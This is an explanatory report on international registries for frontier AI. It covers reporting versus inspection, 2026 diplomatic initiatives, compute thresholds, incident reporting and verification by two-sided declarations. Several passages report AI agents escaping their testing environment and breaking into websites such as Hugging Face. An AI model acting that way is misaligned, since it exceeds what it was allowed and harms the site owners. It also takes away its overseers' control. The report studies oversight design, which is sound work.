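# International registries for tracking frontier AI without inspection powers

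## What a registry without inspection is, and who wants one for AI

An international registry for frontier AI would be a shared record to which governments or companies submit information, in a set format, about their advanced models, their large computing projects, and the serious incidents they have suffered or caused. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system caused grave harm or came close to it, though reporting schemes define the threshold differently. The keeper of a registry without inspection has no right to enter a laboratory or data centre, or to see anything the reporting party wants to withhold.

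Until recently this was a question for policy researchers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries brought up AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 the year before and three in 2017. Gill traced the concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models.

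### From declaration to inspection

Registers differ in how much they depend on the good faith of the people who fill them in. Some rely on voluntary declaration, where a declaration is a single statement that a party submits about itself. For example, hikers can often write their names and route in a book at the start of a mountain trail. They don't have to, so there may be hikers on the mountain who aren't in the book, but it is still useful because hardly any hiker has a reason to lie in it.

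The law requires households to fill in a census form, and the statistics office then mostly takes their word for how many people sleep in the house. A rule that sets out who must declare what, to whom and by when is called a reporting obligation. It gives the household a legal reason to answer, but it gives the statistics office no new way of knowing whether the answer is true.

AI activity can be checked through outside monitoring or inspection. Outside monitoring means collecting evidence without access rights, for example from satellite images, trade data or public documents. Inspection, as the term is used here, requires a right of access to sites, records or systems, like a hygiene inspector's right to enter a restaurant kitchen and open the fridge even if the owner objects.

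Verification is broader than inspection. It covers any check of a declaration against evidence that the declaring party does not control. The neighbour's count of cars is a rough example. So a registry without inspection need not take every declaration on trust.

Voluntary testing, which is common in AI, does not fit neatly into this range. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to a July 2026 article by Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme. The two bodies can examine a model only because the company agreed to provide it, and since the company may withdraw that agreement, it has not accepted inspection.

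### Four tests of tracking

Tracking frontier AI means knowing, at any moment, roughly where the frontier lies, who has reached it and what has gone wrong there. Whether a registry can provide this knowledge depends on its coverage (the share of relevant actors that report at all), accuracy (how true and complete their reports are), timeliness (how soon events appear in the registry) and relevance (whether the reported facts are the ones needed to judge the state of frontier AI).

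A registry can do well on most of these and still fail, so averaging the four scores would be misleading. Suppose ten companies train frontier models and nine report truthfully, promptly and about the right things. Coverage is 90 per cent, but if the tenth company has the strongest model, the registry is wrong about what its readers most want to know. If all ten report but one leaves out a model that it uses only in-house, readers get the same mistaken picture, this time because a report is inaccurate. If all ten report everything once a year, the registry describes last year's frontier. And if they report within a day, but on a form about how many customers each model has, readers will learn much more about the market than about what the models can do.

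The example also suggests that inspection mainly helps with accuracy, and with coverage if inspectors are allowed to search for undeclared sites. It can't make up for a form with the wrong questions, and the time it takes may make a registry slower.

### Facts first

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for starting with shared information and leaving enforcement to others. It proposed an international body that would collect and analyse facts about AI and let governments decide what to do about them. The body would have six functions. It would keep a standardised database of incidents, recording each system's purpose, its uses and how its makers trained and evaluated it. It would assemble a registry of crucial AI systems. It would pool data on spending, geography and applications, which was then scattered across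 many sources, and run working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as labour markets and health care. It would offer governments model laws to adapt. It would also publish an annual report with forecasts, mostly about technologies two or three years away.

The argument behind the list is that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that much about AI remains opaque, often deliberately. The proposal by Mulgan and colleagues does not require states to agree on what AI should be allowed to do. They expected China to restrict what language models may say and the United States to want as much freedom as possible, and they thought both would need shared knowledge to decide their own priorities. Governments that joined would not give up any decisions, which is presumably why *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version of the proposal by Mulgan,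 Malone and colleagues, calls the observatory "the most feasible step".

Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has supplied governments with climate science since 1988. They conceded that an AI observatory would have to work much faster, which is the same point as the timeliness test. A second difference seems to me more serious for any registry. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission, whereas an observatory would learn about an unreleased model's capabilities only if the company or an employee disclosed them. Even this proposal, the one most favorable to unverified reporting, includes some protection against untrue reports. It includes incentives for whistleblowers, similar to those the US government offers, and says that the registry should "ideally" set rules for access to models.

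The observatory's registry would also be of limited relevance to anyone interested in frontier AI. It would select systems by the number of people they affect, the hours people spend with them and the stakes involved. Those criteria are sensible for studying AI in society, but a model that a laboratory is still testing has no public users and would score close to zero on the first two. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under test, so the registry would probably not have listed them beforehand, though the incident database might have recorded the break-in afterwards.

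The idea still has supporters. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, and gives incident monitoring as an example. She thinks countries might be able to work together to detect incidents and share information about them, which would spare each country from building its own surveillance system.

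### Reporting on the way to verification

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal that goes further. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two leaders call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They call on governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also call on UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

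The Call's wording suggests that reporting comes first and verification later, though it does not say so explicitly. Governments are to share incident reports but only to explore the institution. How much checking that institution would do is also unclear. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, from the Swiss outlet cash.ch, reported that the institution would carry out checks. The commitment in the English text is weaker, because a body can enable verification by agreeing on methods and training staff without ever visiting anyone.

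The Call also does not bind its signatories. It creates no agency or testing regime and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it the day it launched and urged states to explore the institution, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

### Staff and access

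Accascina argues that the UN has produced reports, recommendations and summits about the uses and effects of AI but has no meaningful presence where companies build and release frontier models. He says it has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, no arrangement for evaluating training runs, and no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders. His precedent is again the IAEA, whose staff work inside the plants that handle nuclear material. Their work gives countries without a nuclear programme an assurance that they could not produce themselves and that declarations would not provide.

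He acknowledges that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that neither shows much willingness to open its laboratories to a multilateral body. He replies that the same was true of nuclear technology in 1953, when Washington and Moscow held most of the capability, and that the IAEA was still founded four years later because both sides decided they would rather be able to see what the other was doing.

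He first asks for something much smaller than an IAEA: a standing evaluation unit, built from existing UN bodies such as its International Computing Center, and an invitation to the laboratories to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington. That would give the UN staff and some access, but no right of inspection. The laboratories might well agree, since, as he says, a globally accepted credential is valuable. But his own article gives a reason to doubt that their agreement would be enough. He recounts how an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and the US Commerce Department released it two weeks later to about a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions, and a government that can switch a model off abroad can presumably also stop a company from showing it to the UN.

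Others think the whole discussion wastes time. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, told cash.ch that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His objection is to waiting for a treaty, and it largely doesn't apply to a modest registry, which prosecutors could use to learn about incidents.

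### Who has signed what

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission were the first to sign the Call. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Gill in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, which does not name the new signatories.

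A registry's coverage depends far more on who signs than on how many sign. If frontier development is as concentrated as Accascina says, a registry could miss most of it when a few key parties stay out, even if every signatory reports faithfully.

However, companies can accept commitments that their governments have not, and two of the leading American developers have done so. On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and developers for a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it that day, as did ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders,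 dpa-AFX reported.

The signatories' commitments come closer to a registry than anything in the Finnish and Norwegian text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standardised formats and gather them in a common public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. "Non-sensitive" could cover a great deal or very little. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron has since argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, which would give companies a stronger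 reason to sign than to report fully afterwards.

The American government keeps tight control at home but is reluctant to commit itself abroad. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance criticised excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a closing statement on open, transparent and safe AI that 61 states endorsed, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. In September 2026 President Donald Trump had technology executives sign an agreement that The Brussels Times, in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, describes as mainly self-regulation. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who once advised Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond convening discussions would depend on persuading Washington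 to invest in the institution, "an extremely uphill task". American officials do still attend international meetings, including Macron's in November, where the Treasury Secretary was present.

China's absence is harder to interpret. China signed the February 2025 statement and has put its own AI resolution before the General Assembly. The Straits Times reported that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. But two governments can share information privately while refusing to enter any of it in a record that others may read. By staying off the list of signatories, Beijing has made no commitment to these initiatives, though it has not necessarily rejected oversight in principle.

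Britain and Japan, which both took part in Macron's meeting, stand somewhere in between. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027; Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, in Libnanews' account. A registry can accommodate different approaches, but if each country defines a serious incident for itself, nobody can add up the entries.

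### The Bridgetown call

On 23 November the UN and the government of Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had ruled out a treaty or binding rules beforehand, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres asked states to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for AI risk management "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Speaking to reporters at the close, he made a much easier request, asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX.

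According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and supervision of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage this alone. The list includes no registry of models. The closest item is cross-border reporting of serious incidents, which Berliner Zeitung lists among the framework's aims. Before the summit, Gill told Goldberg that he also wanted countries to share information on near misses and use common terminology, without uniform global regulation.

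In remarks carried by Head Topics, Gill cited the World Development Report 2026 and said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. This shortage could limit a registry's coverage, because a government may be willing to report incidents but have nobody to detect them.

Berliner Zeitung called the closing declaration a political appeal without firm financial commitments, and found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything. The next meetings are the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, a summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 in Manchester in December. Guterres's one-year deadline will have passed by the December meeting, and his successor will inherit it because he leaves office at the end of 2026.

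## What an AI registry would record, and when

The governments that signed appeals in the autumn of 2026 left the design of a registry for later, but researchers had already drafted most of the parts. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, came closest to a finished design, with a national register of frontier models, a list of fields and numerical thresholds for inclusion. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, focused on who should receive which information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries, including aviation, rail and nuclear power, report their accidents. They described seven ways in which reporting systems differ: the system's purpose, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how close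 it came to causing harm, whether the law compels reporting, who learns the reporter's name, and what happens after a report.

These researchers all see a use for more reporting, but they disagree about when a model should be registered, whether the registry should include incidents, and who should be able to read it.

### Who reports

The developer is the obvious party to register a model, because nobody else knows how large it is or how it performed in tests. McKernon and colleagues would accept entries only from a legal entity with a registered address and emergency contact details, so a regulator would know whom to contact and, if necessary, sue.

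Developers know less about what happens once other people use their models. A company whose network an AI agent has entered may notice before the agent's developer does. Wei and Heim cite aviation, where one study estimated that reports to the US aviation regulator covered 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent. An AI incident registry that accepted reports only from developers would miss similar contributions from other people.

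Cloud providers and chip sellers have records of who bought how much computing power. Their reports are most useful when the registry's keeper can compare them with the developer's.

An international body cannot fine anyone, so McKernon and colleagues want states to keep national registers, with fields similar enough that one entry could serve in several countries. An international registry would collect what the national ones pass on. Wei and Heim describe a precedent at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose incident reporting system generally admits only countries that already run a national one. The national systems deal with minor events and report any event with lessons for others. A drawback for frontier AI is that the two governments with most of the developers would decide what the rest of the world learns about their own companies.

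### Compute as a trigger

A registry also needs a trigger, the fact about a model that obliges someone to report it. McKernon and colleagues wanted to catch every model that poses a serious risk without also registering thousands that don't. They would ideally have based the trigger on what a model can do, but in 2024 they judged the available tests too poor for that, so they based it on size. A model would have to be registered if it reached any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one), or 10¹² active parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model that are used to process each token). The threshold for operations would be only 10²³ for models trained mainly on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or shown to make such work easier.

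The number of operations is called training compute, and engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. It is also the measure that lawmakers have preferred, with a line at 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in an American order that has since lapsed. Its attraction is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from two numbers that it has to choose anyway:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

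The 6 in the formula is the number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an official example that matches the formula, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

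Suppose a frontier model has 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion) active parameters and is trained on 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above a threshold of 10²⁵ and a little under half of 10²⁶. The developer then trains the model further, for instance by having it practise tasks and rewarding good results. This uses another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶.

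Whether the developer has to report at 10²⁶ FLOP depends on what counts as training. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers of general-purpose models to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 practice answers, trains on the best ten and publishes none of them must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Suppose the imaginary model's later training included 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to generate answers that the developer threw away. The possible totals are then as follows.

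| What the developer counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| All training except discarded answers | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| All training, discarded answers included | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

McKernon and colleagues include retraining and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) but have no rule for discarded answers. If two honest developers had identical models, one could therefore be above the threshold and the other below it.

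The error permitted in compute figures could also let a developer avoid registering. McKernon and colleagues would accept a figure within 10 per cent of an independent assessment, and the Commission allows 30 per cent. The imaginary developer could put its total at 9.9 × 10²⁵, stay within the 10 per cent margin, and conclude that it had nothing to register. A registry can easily address this by setting the reporting threshold somewhat below the number that matters to its readers.

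### Distillation and cheaper training

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small student model on the output of a large teacher model, and the student learns much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the compute used to generate the teacher's unpublished output but not the compute used to train the teacher.

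Suppose the imaginary model above is the teacher, and a student with 5 × 10¹⁰ active parameters learns from 5 × 10¹² tokens, all written by the teacher. Training the student takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing the tokens takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's total is 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the teacher's and below even the European threshold. The student is probably weaker than the teacher, but its compute doesn't show by how much.

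A field for parent models would help only if the parent is in the registry, and it might not be. McKernon and colleagues require registration before a model's public release, so a developer could keep the teacher in-house, release only the student, and register neither. Both rules are reasonable on their own, but together they could leave even the world's best model unregistered.

The compute needed to train a model to a given standard is also falling. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that it halves every eight to nine months. If that pace holds, a developer could match the imaginary model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP within about two and a half years. Meanwhile, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also notes that the EU's law has no formula for moving its threshold automatically. A fixed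 threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while missing more and more capable ones.

### Capability, spending and internal use

A trigger based on capability would cover the distilled student. McKernon and colleagues hoped that tests would eventually replace their measures of size, and gave the example of an 80 per cent score on a test of whether a model can copy itself and keep running without help. But the developer runs the test, and only after training. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A trigger tied to test results would discourage testing further, because a developer that skipped the test would have nothing to report. Making certain tests compulsory would fix this, but McKernon and colleagues thought that premature in 2024.

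Spending could also trigger registration, though none of the three proposals uses it. A government could require a return from any company that spent more than a set amount on developing AI in the past year. Accountants already check such figures, which would include the exploratory research that the Commission lets developers leave out of their compute totals. However, a company that owns its chips records lower costs than one that rents them, and a state laboratory may not keep comparable accounts. Distilled models also require little money or compute to develop. Spending is a fairly good guide to which companies should file returns, though a poor one to which models are dangerous.

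*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models inside the company to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. It recommends that developers disclose such a model's capabilities, its uses, the safety measures around it and who in the company is responsible for governing it. If the first day of internal use triggered registration, the teacher in the example would enter the registry whether or not the developer ever released it. But it is hard to say when testing ends and use begins, since a model that writes code for the team testing it is arguably being tested and used at the same time.

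A registry can use spending to determine which companies must file, expected compute to prompt an early notice, and internal use to set the date for a full entry. A compute threshold alone is simpler to administer, but companies can now stay below it too easily.

### What goes into an entry

McKernon and colleagues propose that each entry record names, addresses and release status, along with the number of parameters, the training compute, the amount and broad types of data, and a general description of the model's architecture. Developers would also state whether outsiders can download the model's weights (the parameter values needed to run it), and describe the model's purpose, their security measures and how they monitor the model after release. McKernon and colleagues aim to ask for as little as possible, and mostly for information that developers have already written down. They leave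 out the sources of the training data, at least at first, because companies treat them as trade secrets and fear lawsuits over them.

Kolt and colleagues would also have developers report planned training runs, the objectives they set for the model in training, and statistics on how people use it. The proposals differ most clearly on data centres. Kolt and colleagues would have developers disclose the locations of training sites, but only to governments. McKernon and colleagues would have developers name any cloud provider and report the total speed of the computers, but not their locations, because the addresses could help a saboteur or a spy.

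Test results are the most relevant field for identifying frontier models, but they are also the weakest field in McKernon and colleagues' design, because developers would report whichever tests they happened to run. If one company submits a coding test and another a biology test, nobody can use the results to rank the two models. Signatories of the Paris Call promised standardised formats for evaluation results, but these would help only if the companies also ran some of the same tests.

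### When a report is due

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) argues that developers should notify their government before they begin a frontier training run. He thinks the burden would be light because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

McKernon and colleagues prefer that developers register a model just before its public release. They argue that an earlier entry would be less reliable because the developer cannot yet assess the model's abilities or know how much compute the later training will take. Developers would also have to file entries for many models they never release. They concede that a model can do harm before release if it escapes control during testing or someone steals its weights. That risk looks much more serious than it did in 2024, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in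 July 2026.

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, and whether governments should be informed before other readers.

A developer can send a short notice early and a full entry later, so a registry doesn't need to choose a single date. The Commission's guidelines already provide for the early notice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of expecting to reach it, and must state its compute estimate and how it arrived at it.

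Entries also go out of date, so McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct theirs twice a year. They thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 were too burdensome, and annual reports too infrequent for such a fast-moving field. Between updates, a developer could add a new version of a model to an existing family by name alone, unless it exceeded the family's previous best by about 20 per cent in size, compute or data. The later training in the worked example adds 125 per cent, so it would require a full entry. But if each version counts as the new best, a developer could double a model's compute through four successive increases of 19 per cent without ever filing a full entry. Measuring every increase against the last full entry would prevent this.

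### Incidents on a separate form

In the register McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would describe how they monitor a released model and when they would alert the authorities. The register would not record incidents themselves, which might go to another database. Kolt and colleagues would include incidents in theirs, along with near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

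Wei and Heim's evidence supports separating a system meant for learning from one meant for holding companies to account, because the two need different rules. A pilot who expects a fine for reporting a mistake will tend to keep quiet. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can report to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports and, with some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. An international registry that cannot punish anyone would resemble NASA in this respect, but only if the governments that read the reports agreed not to use them to prosecute.

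When American railways copied the aviation system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the system suits AI, where competition discourages companies from sharing information, and accidents can occur in almost any industry.

A registry could require companies to report severe harm in stages, with a brief notice soon after discovery and the details once they have investigated. Companies could report near misses, which are much more common, voluntarily and without penalty. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody, and fewer than 1 per cent had caused major harm.

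A registry needs to define reportable incidents as carefully as it defines how to count compute. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. If an AI registry exempted "contained" incidents, for example, companies would soon describe many incidents as contained to avoid reporting them.

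### Two declarations of one transaction

Every figure so far comes from the developer. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking it. But when a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider also has a record, because providers already log the type of chips, the hours used and the power drawn to bill their customers.

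In two-sided reporting, each party to a transaction declares it separately. States do this for arms transfers, and the exporter's and importer's figures sometimes differ. For AI, the natural pairs are the developer and its cloud provider, and the seller and buyer of chips. The registry's keeper can find mismatches by comparing the two declarations, without inspecting either party. This is a form of verification because the developer does not control the provider's declaration.

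In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on a common type of AI chip yield 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the imaginary model's 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 61 million chip-hours. The developer declares that it rented 45 million of them from a cloud provider and ran the other 16 million in its own data centre. The provider declares that it sold the developer 70 million, which is 25 million more than the developer declared renting. Those extra chip-hours would be enough for another 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost as much as the model's initial training.

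The keeper can now ask the developer about those hours but has no proof of anything, because the developer may have spent them on failed experiments or on answering its customers' queries. The records can be compared only if the developer and the provider use the same unit, the same period and the same name for the customer. McKernon and colleagues include the provider's name among their fields, so the keeper would know which provider's records to look for, but their proposal doesn't require the provider to file anything. Belfield's proposal comes closer, because it includes reports on large data centres and on large cloud jobs for foreign customers.

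A determined developer could get around two-sided reporting by splitting the work between several providers, so that each sees only a modest job. Ansari adds that billing records do not cover computers that a developer owns. Records of chip sales can help fill that gap. If a seller declares 50,000 chips delivered and the buyer declares 40,000, the keeper can ask about the missing 10,000, although sales records do not show what the chips are used for. Some companies design their own AI chips, run their own cloud and train their own models, so a second declaration adds little because it comes from the same company.

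A single declaration can still be useful when the other party has refused to join. If a cloud provider in a participating state reports a very large job for a developer elsewhere, the registry holds some information about that developer, even if the developer has never filed a declaration itself. Two-sided reporting can therefore improve coverage as well as accuracy, if the countries where the big providers and chip sellers are based take part.

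### Who may read it

McKernon and colleagues would open the register to approved government officials. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model. Kolt and colleagues would reserve information about development for governments, but would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with independent experts, and with other developers if those developers also report.

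Companies object mainly that a registry could expose trade secrets, since a competitor that learns a model's architecture, size and compute has a head start on building something similar. McKernon and colleagues reply that a description can be precise enough for an expert to tell the model from others and still too general to help anyone copy it. Kolt and colleagues argue similarly that an incident report can describe the dangerous use without revealing how the developer built the model. These are good replies, but they don't cover the compute figure, which is both commercially sensitive and the number a registry most needs. Publishing a range and keeping the exact figure confidential would be a tolerable compromise.

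The security objection is stronger. A store of test results and security arrangements would attract spies, and criminals could learn from the test results which model to misuse and how. McKernon and colleagues note that nuclear regulators manage to hold dangerous information, but they also cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records. They propose collecting less information and guarding it well.

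That answer is somewhat weaker for an international registry. Kolt and colleagues would share information only with governments that can protect it, understand it, act on it and do so impartially. Few UN members would meet all four conditions. Removing developers' names would not help much, because there are so few frontier developers that an informed reader could often guess which one was meant.

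But secrecy makes a registry less accurate. A former employee or a competitor can contradict a false statement in a public field, while one that only five officials can read may stand for years. So the registry should by default publish whatever would not help a thief or a rival, which is more than the bare look-up that McKernon and colleagues allow. A second tier, covering test results and safeguards, could go to member states with adequate security. Exact compute and the two sides' chip-hours could stay with the keeper, who needs them for the comparison.

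Kolt and colleagues' rule that only those who report may read others' reports could also apply to states. It would give the United States and China a reason to join, though perhaps not a strong one, since each presumably has other ways of learning about the other. Applied strictly, it would also exclude all countries without a frontier developer, which have the fewest other sources of information.

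### What follows from silence

A missing entry may mean that a company has trained nothing reportable, is late, or is hiding a model. To tell these apart, the registry needs a list of companies that must file even when they have nothing to declare. A spending threshold could determine which companies are on the list. A company that files "nothing to report" while it runs a frontier model has made a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission and harder to excuse as an oversight.

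McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a share of their annual turnover or a fixed sum per day. They expect more from a second measure, banning businesses from using any model that should be registered but isn't. A phone maker or search engine company would then check the public look-up before signing a contract. This is a clever use of the market, but it doesn't affect models that developers never sell.

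Belfield would authorise developers to train frontier models only if they accept oversight. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now, arguing that nobody yet knows which standards a licence should impose. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as they report in good faith. They also want companies that report honestly to be protected from lawsuits, since those companies would otherwise bear a legal risk that companies could avoid by staying silent.

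All of these penalties except the deposit depend on a national government. The keeper of an international registry could only publish the names of companies and states whose reports are overdue and ask the state concerned for an explanation.

### A sample entry

The entry below and the companies in it are invented. The entry uses the model from the worked example, but with a smaller mismatch in chip-hours. Its fields come from the proposals above and the additions suggested here.

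| Field | Invented entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Example Labs Ltd | Public |
| Model and family | Example-3, first version in its family | Public |
| Status | In internal use since 7 June 2027; public release planned for 20 September 2027 | Member states; public after release |
| Triggers | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP; internal use | Public |
| Early notice | Filed 18 January 2027, before training began | Public |
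| Parameters | 4 × 10¹¹ active; 2.4 × 10¹² in total | Keeper only |
| Training data | 2 × 10¹³ tokens of text, images and computer code | Types public; amount keeper only |
| Training compute | 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, of which 1.5 × 10²⁵ for discarded answers | Public as "1 to 3 × 10²⁶"; exact figure keeper only |
| Method of estimate | Formula for initial training, chip logs for later training; error up to 10 per cent | Member states |
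| Parent models | None | Public |
| Chip-hours, developer's declaration | 45 million rented from Example Cloud; 16 million in own data centre | Keeper only |
| Chip-hours, provider's declaration | Example Cloud sold 52 million to Example Labs | Keeper only |
| Mismatch | 7 million chip-hours; developer attributes them to abandoned experiments; question still open | Keeper only |
| Capability tests | Completed 12 of 40 simulated cyber-attacks; no test of biological skills yet | Member states |
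| Internal uses | Writing and testing research code, with staff approval for each change | Member states |
| Weights | Not available for download | Public |
| Incidents | One near miss, reported on a separate form | Member states |
| Next update due | 7 December 2027 | Public |

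## What theory says about reports nobody can check

In the sample entry, the developer attributed 7 million unexplained chip-hours to abandoned experiments, and the registry's keeper cannot tell whether that is true. Since at least the early 1980s, economists have studied how far to believe someone who has a reason to mislead. Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to arms control. Most of this work was about salesmen or weapons, so its implications for an AI registry depend on how well its assumptions fit one.

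### When words cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false, and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Both are rational and know how far their wishes differ. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true value lies in.

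Their best-known example applies easily to AI. Suppose that a model's capability lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that a government wants its estimate to be accurate. The developer wants the estimate to be 10 points too low, because a lower estimate brings less attention from regulators. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the government's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

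A developer that wants the government to underestimate its model's score by 10 points would report 70 for an 80-point model if the government took exact figures at face value. The government would learn to add 10 points, the developer would then subtract 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the developer can credibly say whether the model scores above or below 70. On a 100-point scale, the government will estimate 35 if it hears "below 70" and 85 if it hears "above 70", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model scores exactly 70 wants an estimate of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with weaker models prefer the lower estimate and those with stronger models prefer the higher one, so they tell the truth too.

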